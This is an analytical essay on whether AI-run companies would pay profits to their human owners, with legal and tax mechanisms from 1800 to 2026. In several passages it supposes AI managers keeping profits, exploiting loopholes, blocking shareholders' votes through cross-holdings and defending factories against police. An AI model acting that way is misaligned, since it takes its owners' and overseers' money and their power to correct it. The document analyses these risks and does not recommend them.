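An AI chief executive can't outvote a majority of the shareholders unless it controls shares. AI-run companies could permanently ignore their owners only if the owners lost their power to choose directors.

Shareholders might give away their control of firms. Many people already leave their votes to the managers of investment funds, who could leave the decisions to AI systems. The only check on the AI system running a firm would then be another AI system. Pueyo pointed out that automated systems already carried out between half and two thirds of American share trading, and took this as a sign that human investors were becoming unnecessary. But a program that trades shares for a pension fund doesn't own them. The pensioners are still entitled to the proceeds, even if nobody needs their judgment.

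Governments could also stop enforcing shareholders' rights. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things and cooperate. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions could serve people less, even if no AI system seizes power. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI-run companies, for instance, would have less reason to side with a shareholder against one of them.

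But dependence is only one reason governments protect people. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. Pensioners do vote, however, and votes might no longer matter once the government didn't need workers or soldiers. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this with some effort, but not by default.

An essay published online in 2025 argued from history that owning capital will not protect humans. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlled the government. Within two centuries, they were minor players at best. New fortunes came from factories and railways, in which landowners had often not invested. They couldn't buy a share of every new business, since many began small and grew on their own profits, and they didn't understand the new industries well enough to charge industrialists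 the most they would have paid for land. The essay predicted that AI systems able to own property would build up capital as the industrialists had, and that AI managers would know far more about their companies than human shareholders did.

The author also argued that even if only 1% of new value went to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share would eventually fall to almost nothing. This is true, but it could take a very long time. If the economy doubled in each round and the owners lost 1% of their share each time, after ten rounds they would still have about 90% of an economy 1,024 times its original size.

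The aristocrats' share shrank, but their tenants generally did pay the rent, so they are a poor example of owners who couldn't get paid. One reader replied that the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich on average. The author agreed that people would probably live better than before, at least during the transition. Another reader pointed out that the industrialists the aristocrats dealt with were working for themselves. The aristocrats would have done much better if half of all industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer, as aligned AI systems would be for their owners.

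AI-run companies might also disobey their shareholders and the courts. In Critch's story, people discover the problem when the factories are already too well defended for anyone to stop them. If an AI system can hold a factory against the police, shares and court orders give people little power over it, and unpaid dividends would be one of their smaller problems.

### Whether investors would fund such a company

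Investors have no reason to buy shares in a company they know will never pay shareholders, unless they hope to sell to someone more optimistic. Companies that can credibly promise payouts therefore have an advantage, which Pueyo's argument leaves out.

If investors see a 30% chance that a company will never pay them, they might offer $70 for a share that would otherwise be worth $100. To raise $700 million, the company would have to sell ten million shares instead of seven million. A rival that investors trusted could raise the same money at a lower cost.

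A company that pays dividends could also grow faster than one that keeps all its profits, if it raises enough from new investors. A company that earns 20% a year on its capital, pays out 5% of that capital and raises another 10% from new investors grows at 25% a year, compared with 20% for one that reinvests all its profits and raises nothing. Companies as a group could raise more than they paid out only while people had wages to invest. Without wages, the money investors put into young companies would have to come from dividends paid by mature ones.

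Investors lose this bargaining power once a company can fund its growth from its own profits. Investors who want a guaranteed payout therefore need to secure it before they buy shares. The buyers of Anthropic and SpaceX shares did not do this.

Some companies may hardly need investors. Alexander described an automated taxi service that is little more than a program that matches drivers with passengers and takes a small cut in digital currency to pay for computing power. A single programmer could release it with no shareholders, and a government that wanted to shut it down might have to arrest every driver and passenger. Businesses like this could spread without anyone financing them, whereas a company that makes steel or computer chips needs billions of dollars before it earns anything.

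### Prices as a check on AI agents

Prices might also constrain AI agents by making waste expensive. An agent that uses $100 of electricity and steel to make something customers value at $80 loses money, and if it keeps doing this, it will run out of money to buy more electricity and steel.

Prices don't make a company pay its owners. A company could sell people exactly what they wanted, make a large profit and keep all of it, and it would still pass any test based on prices. Economists who model a whole economy commonly assume that companies' dividends reach households, so models built on that assumption can't be used to test whether AI-run firms would pay them.

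If every company kept its profits and nobody earned wages, people would soon have little to spend. Prices would then mostly reflect what companies were willing to pay for goods such as steel and electricity, and would do little to direct production towards what people needed.

### Owners who prefer to wait

In Trammell and Patel's account, companies keep their profits because their owners want them to. Today, extra capital becomes less useful when there aren't enough workers to use it, because a worker gains little from a third hammer. This lowers the return to people who keep saving and raises wages for everyone else. Once robots can do all the work, they will stay useful as their number grows, and nearly all income will go to the owners of capital.

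People who save more than others would then pull ahead indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to belong eventually to those who started out rich, saved most and invested to maximize long-run returns. They advise anyone who wants a lasting share of the world's wealth to "save almost everything" and to stop their heirs from spending it.

The table of two companies could also describe two families, one that spends 5% of its wealth each year and one that spends nothing. The family that spends nothing could happily hold shares in companies that never pay dividends. Selection here acts on owners instead of managers, so shareholder votes would not stop it. The most patient owners would hold a growing share of the votes, and they would vote against dividends. Owners who wanted a payout could still sell shares to them, but each sale would leave the sellers owning less of the economy.

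About 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel, so they would receive none of a company's profits directly, whether it kept them or paid them all out.

Patient owners may also leave their wealth to heirs who cannot get paid. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to go into family trusts that last for generations and don't let heirs spend the money quickly. The founder of such a trust chose to wait, but a great-grandchild who needs the money may have no more power over the trust than an outside shareholder has over Meta. They also expect charitable foundations to grow. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, the same fraction that the slower company in the table pays out. A foundation that earned 20% a year would still be more than a thousand times larger after 50 years.

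## Rules that force profits out of companies, and proposals for AI-run firms, 1800–2026

Britain passed a law in 1800 against family trusts that reinvest their income for generations. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, had left most of his fortune of about £600,000 to a trust that had to reinvest all its income and pay nobody until the last of nine living male descendants died. Everything would then go to the oldest male descendant.

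Thellusson's family challenged the will and lost their final appeal in the House of Lords in 1805. English law already let people tie up property for the length of such lives, and the judges saw no reason to treat the income differently. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) cites one well-known estimate that the fund would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million.

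Parliament acted before the Lords ruled. Under the Accumulations Act of 1800, a trust could add income to its capital for only one of four periods:

- the lifetime of the person who set it up
- 21 years after that person's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the death
- the childhood of whoever would otherwise have received the income

The Scottish Law Commission describes the Act as a reaction to this will and to the fear that huge landed estates would bring political power. Several American states passed similar laws. A Pennsylvania judge worried in 1849 that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state".

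The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust ran for its full term. When it ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million. It had grown by less than 0.9% a year; at 5%, it would have grown to more than £10 million. Sitkoff blames the slow growth on legal fees, court supervision and rules that steered trustees towards bonds and mortgages.

He also argues, too strictly, that a trust can gather a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments. A trust that earns the same return as other families will outgrow them if it spends nothing and they spend their income. Thellusson's trust failed because it earned so little after costs, and an AI system that could run a fund cheaply and invest it well would not have that problem.

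The Act restricted trusts but not companies. In 1979 an English court held that the restriction did not even cover a trust set up by a company. England and Wales dropped the restriction for most trusts in the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, after several other places had done so. South Africa never had such a restriction and, in the Scottish Law Commission's view, does not appear to have suffered as a result.

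Competition for trust business gave American states a further reason to relax their limits on long trusts, and by 2005 twenty had abolished the main rule on how long a trust can tie up property. Sitkoff and a colleague estimated that about $100 billion had moved into the abolishing states by 2003. They could not tell how much of it was in perpetual trusts, and federal tax breaks explain part of the movement. But a state that keeps a strict limit can lose trust business to other states.

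### Property companies that must pay out 90%

The best-known American rule that compels dividends applies only to companies that opt into it. Congress created the real estate investment trust, or REIT, in 1960. A REIT must earn most of its income from property and pay shareholders at least 90% of its taxable income each year, excluding capital gains. In return, it pays no corporate tax on what it distributes. A REIT that breaks the rule can lose this status and owe ordinary corporate tax, so the tax authority enforces the rule and shareholders don't have to sue.

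A REIT can keep more than 10% of its cash because the 90% rule applies to taxable income. Suppose a REIT has $100 of rent left after running costs and interest. If it can deduct $40 for wear on its buildings, its taxable income is $60 and it has to pay out 90% of that, or $54. It can keep the other $46, although it may need some of that for repairs.

To grow faster, a REIT has to borrow or sell new shares. Ott, Riddiough and Yi found in *Finance, Investment and Investment Performance* (2005) that retained earnings paid for less than a tenth of REITs' investment in the 1980s and 1990s. A REIT that pays $54 in dividends and sells $80 of new shares has taken $26 more from investors than it gave them. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that owners as a group receive money on balance, but managers who want the money back have to ask investors, who can refuse.

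Investors and lenders did refuse in the financial crisis of 2008. The tax authority then let REITs pay up to 90% of a dividend in new shares, and Simon Property Group, the largest American mall owner, did this in early 2009. Its shareholders owed tax on the whole dividend but received only a tenth of it in cash. The rest came as new shares, which took no money out of the company, like Macomber's extra Standard Oil shares. REITs can now usually pay up to 80% of a dividend in shares.

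Some large data center owners, including Equinix and Digital Realty, are already REITs. An AI-run landlord could be one too, but a company that sells the services of AI models could not, because its income isn't rent. An AI manager could keep the profits by giving up REIT status and paying the 21% corporate tax. The payout rule works because most property investors want the tax break and would sell the shares of a REIT that gave it up.

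### Brazil's mandatory dividend

Brazil's 1976 corporation law requires ordinary companies to pay a minimum share of their profit as dividends, which each company sets in its charter. If the charter sets no minimum, the company must distribute half of its adjusted profit. Its shareholders can vote to lower that share, but not below 25%, and most large companies use 25%. At that rate, a company that earns 100 million reais normally puts 5 million into a legal reserve and must pay out at least 23.75 million, a quarter of the rest.

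There are several ways around this:

- A new company can write a lower percentage into its first charter.
- Directors can withhold the dividend by telling the annual meeting that the company's finances do not allow it, though they must pay later if the finances recover.
- A company can set aside profit for likely future losses, or profit it has recorded but not yet received.
- In many private companies, the meeting can agree to pay less if no shareholder present objects.

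In *Mandatory Dividend Rules* (2012), Martins and Novaes found that these loopholes often made the rule easy to avoid. Brazilian companies nevertheless paid higher dividends relative to their share prices than American companies did, and the rule did not seem to make it harder for them to invest. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in dividends was due to the rule, because Brazil did not tax most dividends between 1996 and 2025, which gave companies another reason to pay them.

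In March 2024 the state-controlled oil company Petrobras paid its minimum dividend but held back about 44 billion reais that many investors had expected as an extra dividend. Its shares fell by about 10% in a day. The government, as controlling shareholder, later backed paying half of the withheld amount, and the company paid the rest within the year. The legal minimum had guaranteed the other shareholders their share of 25% of the profit, but whoever controlled the votes decided how much to pay above that.

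An AI manager could avoid the Brazilian rule without using any of its exemptions, because the rule applies only to profit. Spending on research or on training a new model usually reduces profit at once, as does a price cut like Henry Ford's. A company can also avoid the rule by incorporating outside Brazil. The parent company of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank is in the Cayman Islands, where no law requires a minimum dividend, though it probably had other reasons for choosing the Caymans, such as the freedom to give its founder extra votes.

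### Pressure on cash-rich companies in Japan and South Korea

Japan has tried to raise payouts mostly by embarrassing companies. In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked about 3,300 companies to explain how they would earn more than their cost of capital. It was most concerned about companies whose market value was below the net assets in their accounts, as was the case for about half the companies in its top section. Since January 2024 it has published the names of companies that have responded.

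Japanese companies announced more than ¥15 trillion of buybacks in 2024, up from about ¥10 trillion in 2023. Higher profits let them retain more even as they paid out more. The accumulated retained earnings of non-financial companies grew from about ¥304 trillion in March 2013 to ¥637 trillion in March 2025, roughly the country's yearly output. Much of this is invested in factories and foreign subsidiaries rather than held as cash.

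The exchange can't order a dividend, and a company can satisfy it by publishing a plan. Japanese shareholders can set the dividend themselves by majority vote at the annual meeting, unless the charter gives the decision to the board, and a holder of 1% of the votes can propose a larger one. In Delaware, a majority would have to replace the directors to force a payment. Shareholder proposals for larger dividends seldom pass in Japan, partly because many companies there own shares in one another and vote with management.

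South Korea has used taxes as well. From 2015 to 2017, large companies owed an extra 10% on profit they did not use in approved ways. A company could choose between two calculations:

**tax = 10% × (80% of income − investment − wage increases − dividends)**

**tax = 10% × (30% of income − wage increases − dividends)**

A company with income of 100 that invested 30, raised wages by 5 and paid 10 in dividends would owe 3.5 under the first formula and 1.5 under the second. It would owe nothing if it paid another 15 in dividends or invested another 35. Companies could not avoid America's 1936 surtax by investing.

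Dividends from companies on the main Korean exchange rose from about 15 trillion won for 2014 to about 19 trillion for 2015. The government was also using other means to press companies to pay more, so the tax may not have caused the whole increase. In 2018 a new version of the tax stopped counting dividends as an approved use, because the government wanted the money to go to workers and suppliers. A tax on retained profit can therefore push money towards shareholders or away from them, depending on what the government exempts.

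In 2025 South Korea turned to shareholders' rights. A law passed in July made directors answerable to shareholders as well as to the company. Another, passed in August, required the largest companies to offer cumulative voting from September 2026. In an ordinary election, a majority can fill every seat on the board. Cumulative voting lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so a group with more than 1/(n + 1) of the votes can guarantee itself one of n seats. For five seats, the threshold is about 17%.

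Parliament also cut the top tax rate on dividends from companies with high payouts from 45% to 30%, starting in 2026. Companies on the main exchange had paid about 30 trillion won in dividends for 2024, before any of these changes. One outside director can't force a payout, but can ask why the company needs its cash and see the answers. At an AI-run firm, that director would still have to judge the AI manager's explanations.

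### Taxing an AI system's capital

Dividend rules help only shareholders, and only if somebody can enforce them. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what a government should do if AI systems own the capital and use it for their own purposes. They compare the capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it people should harvest each year.

In this model, one AI entity owns everything. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals. The government cannot tax this spending, and people do not benefit from it. The government takes a fraction τ of what remains, and the AI entity reinvests the rest. People receive no wages or dividends, so they live entirely on the tax revenue.

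Suppose the AI entity starts with capital of 100 and has 120 after its own spending. A 4% tax yields 4.8 and leaves 115.2. The next year's tax is 15.2% larger, and so on. (The tax applies to the capital as well as to its growth, so this "4%" takes nearly a quarter of the 20 that the capital earned.)

| Tax rate | Growth of capital | First year's tax | Tax thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6% | 2.4 | 311 |
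| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 335 |
| 10% | 8% | 12 | 121 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

A 2% tax gives people less than a 4% tax for more than thirty years and more from then on. Which is better depends on how much people care about the distant future. Korinek and Lockwood represent this with a discount factor β, which is how much next year's welfare counts compared with this year's. They also assume that welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so that doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of welfare whether the person is rich or poor. Apart from terms that the tax rate does not affect, total welfare is then

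**ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²**

The first part rises with the tax, because people get a larger slice every year. The second falls, because the capital grows more slowly. The sum is highest when

**τ = 1 − β**

If people value next year's welfare at 96% of this year's, the best tax rate is 4%, regardless of how fast the capital grows or what the AI entity's goals are.

That simplicity comes from the logarithm. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, which argues for a lower tax, but it also makes people much richer later, which argues for taking more now. With logarithms the two effects cancel exactly. Korinek and Lockwood also try a version in which the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people become richer, and they think this is closer to the evidence. With the same 20% growth, the best rate rises to about 11%, and people receive 12.7 in the first year and about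 106 thirty years later. If the capital doubled every year before tax, the best rate would be 31%.

The model also assumes that the AI entity spends the same share on its own goals whatever the tax rate. A real AI manager might move resources into whatever the government did not tax. Existing corporate taxes already encourage this. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that spends all its profit on servers may owe almost nothing. A harvest tax would have to fall on the servers. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that taxes on computing power and robots could do this, but only once AI systems dominate the economy. Until then, they favor taxing mainly what people consume, because taxing machines discourages investment that would benefit people.

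A tax also sends the money to different people. A dividend goes only to shareholders, whereas a government can share tax revenue among all its citizens or spend it on something else. A shareholder who lives abroad would receive a dividend but has no claim on the tax revenue. The government doesn't need the directors' approval to collect the tax, but it must be able to seize the assets of a company that doesn't pay.

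Rival countries are the hardest problem for such a tax. If one country takes 4% of capital each year and another takes nothing, the second will have about 3.4 times as much capital as the first after thirty years, even if none moves between them. The second country's people may not receive any of the gains, but their government might still value the military power or the jobs. Many countries have agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, under which one government can sometimes collect what another leaves untaxed. A harvest tax could work the same way. But in January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt American-based companies from the main parts of that system, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

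### A pledge to give away enormous profits

Companies could also commit themselves in advance. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The amount depends on how large a company's profit is compared with the output of the whole world:

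| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, a total of $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. The most profitable technology companies now earn roughly enough to reach the second band. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that made $150 billion would owe $300 million.

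The pledge would apply to profit whether or not the company paid a dividend, so the company could not avoid it by reinvesting. The donations could go to people in any country. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would allow the pledge, because judges would consider its expected cost at the time directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth little. He later made more than $5 billion from them before tax.

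O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes. An obvious one is to split up. If the $5 trillion company became ten companies that each earned $500 billion, each would owe only about $2.3 billion, for a total of $23 billion instead of $488 billion. The same shareholders could own all ten. A well-written pledge would add together the profits of related companies, but an AI manager could look for a looser relationship that the pledge did not cover. Somebody would also need the legal right to sue if a company did not pay.

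The pledge to donate profits is voluntary, so a company that signs may have to compete with rivals that haven't. If two companies reinvest all their profits and grow by 20% a year, and one then has to donate a tenth of its profit each year, its growth will fall to 18%. After thirty years, the company that doesn't donate will be about 1.7 times as large. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies that sign to stay competitive with those that don't, which is partly why the donation rates start so low.

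OpenAI's history gives some idea of how long a voluntary limit might last. In 2019 it capped what its first outside investors could earn at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025, when it needed to attract investors, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company. The cap had never forced OpenAI to hand over any money.

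### Public funds that own AI shares

A government could buy shares in AI companies instead of taxing the companies. Korinek and Lockwood favor doing this early, through a public investment fund or direct stakes. The shares will earn modest returns if AI has modest effects, but they may become very valuable if AI replaces most workers, just as the government loses its income from taxes on wages. Buying shares at the market price also doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on capital can.

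A fund with 10% of a company's shares receives 10% of its dividends, which is nothing if the company doesn't pay any. The fund can sell its shares or vote for directors who will pay, but even Norway's fund, the largest in the world, owns on average only about 1.5% of each listed company. When the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and so gave up much of its power to demand a dividend.

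A fund that receives money still has to pay it out to people. Alaska's oil fund has paid a dividend to nearly every resident since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the amount set aside for the dividend, so each recipient got $1,022. Alaskans could vote him out of office, and the residents of an AI-rich state would need the same power over whoever ran its fund.

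A fund doesn't depend on other countries adopting the same policy, because it can buy shares in foreign companies. But it then relies on foreign courts and governments to protect its rights. If governments waited until AI companies were clearly going to dominate the economy, the shares would already be expensive, and most of the gains would have gone to earlier investors.

### Companies owned by people and run by AI

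In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it, and a public registry would record who they are. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its main purpose is to let courts work out who is responsible when one of a huge number of interacting AI agents causes harm.

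Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. AI systems may make all the recommendations, but people still have to vote to declare a dividend. An A-corp would remove that step. When it was set up, its owner would give an AI manager a digital key. The manager could then spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. The law would recognize only actions that carried a valid signature.

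Payouts would depend most on who could cancel the AI manager's signing key. If the registry let the owner cancel it and appoint another manager, an AI system that refused to sign a dividend could lose control the same day, whereas shareholders can take a year or more to overcome a human board's refusal. If the owner had to persuade a court first, the AI system could spend the money in the meantime, and every payment would be legally valid.

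Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to look after an A-corp's money carefully because they need it for computing power and for whatever they want to achieve. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would generally pursue their top managers' goals. A manager would have good reason to obey the law, since a fine would leave it with fewer resources. But a dividend would also leave it with fewer resources, so the same motive would make it want to keep the profit.

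In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues consider an owner who takes all the A-corp's assets as dividends and closes it. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would then be paying managers to stay loyal, as owners ordinarily do, although it would be hard to know what an AI system would accept.

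Arbel and colleagues also answer the objection that A-corps might gather most of the world's wealth. They argue that governments could tax A-corps and that people would still have the vote. The registry would help with taxation, since a tax office has to know what a company owns and who is behind it, but it would work only if AI agents had to use it. Arbel and colleagues think that companies dealing with AI agents should eventually have to check that each one belongs to a registered A-corp, much as banks check their customers' identities. If the countries with such a law were large enough to matter, they could then refuse to trade with agents from countries without one.

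An AI agent could instead become a legal person with no human owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses this as one way to make agents answerable in court, and notes that each agent would need assets a court could seize. Nobody would be entitled to dividends from such an agent. People would receive only the taxes, fines and damages it paid, and whatever it chose to spend or give away.

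### Companies that vote on their own owners' behalf

All these devices are weaker if companies can vote on who runs them. Section 160 of Delaware's corporation law prevents the simplest case by barring a company from voting shares in itself, whether it owns them directly or through another company in which it holds a majority of the votes. Suppose a parent owns 60% of a subsidiary, and the subsidiary owns 55% of the parent. The parent's managers could otherwise reelect themselves indefinitely by telling the subsidiary how to vote. Section 160 leaves the decision to the people who own the other 45% of the parent.

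If a company buys back all but one of its shares, the rule also lets the holder of the last share elect the whole board and tell it to pay out the money.

Managers can try to stay just outside the rule. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), a Delaware case, a small holding company owned about 40% of a public company. The public company held an investment worth nearly all of the holding company's value but carrying only about 9% of the holding company's votes. Two men held the rest of those votes and could use the public company's money to help them control it. Chancellor Allen rejected a narrow reading of the law that would have allowed this arrangement, because the law was meant to stop managers from using a company's money to keep themselves in power.

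Delaware's rule is harder to apply to the ring of ten companies described earlier, which between them own 90% of one another's shares. No company in the ring owns a majority of any other, so the rule, read literally, would not stop the managers from outvoting human shareholders. A court might follow Allen and consider the ring's purpose, but shareholders would have to sue and show that it existed to entrench managers.

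Some countries set a lower threshold. In South Korea, if one company owns more than 10% of another, the second can't vote its shares in the first. Ten companies that each held exactly 10% of each of the others would still keep their votes. In a ring of nine, each would need 11.25% of each of the others for the ring to hold the same 90% of every company, so all of them would lose their votes and people would control every company with their 10%. Japan's threshold is 25%, and a ring of five could stay below it. With enough companies, a ring can stay below any fixed threshold. A law that counted only votes traceable to people would close this gap, and so would the A-corp's requirement of human owners if it applied at every level.

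Managers can also turn such a rule against their owners. In January 2025 Young Poong, the largest shareholder of the metals company Korea Zinc, was trying to win control of Korea Zinc's board. The day before the vote, an Australian subsidiary of Korea Zinc bought just over 10% of Young Poong. Korea Zinc then refused to count Young Poong's votes, about a quarter of the total. In March a court ruled this unlawful because the subsidiary was the wrong kind of company. Korea Zinc moved the shares to a different subsidiary, and the court let it block the votes at the next meeting. An AI manager looking for a lawful way to block its owners' votes could copy this at any company with a large corporate shareholder.

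The law of the place where a company incorporates usually decides who can vote. A Delaware company would normally need its shareholders' approval to move somewhere with weaker rules. The founders of a new company, however, can choose the weaker rules from the start, and people who buy its shares later can protect themselves only by reading the charter first.
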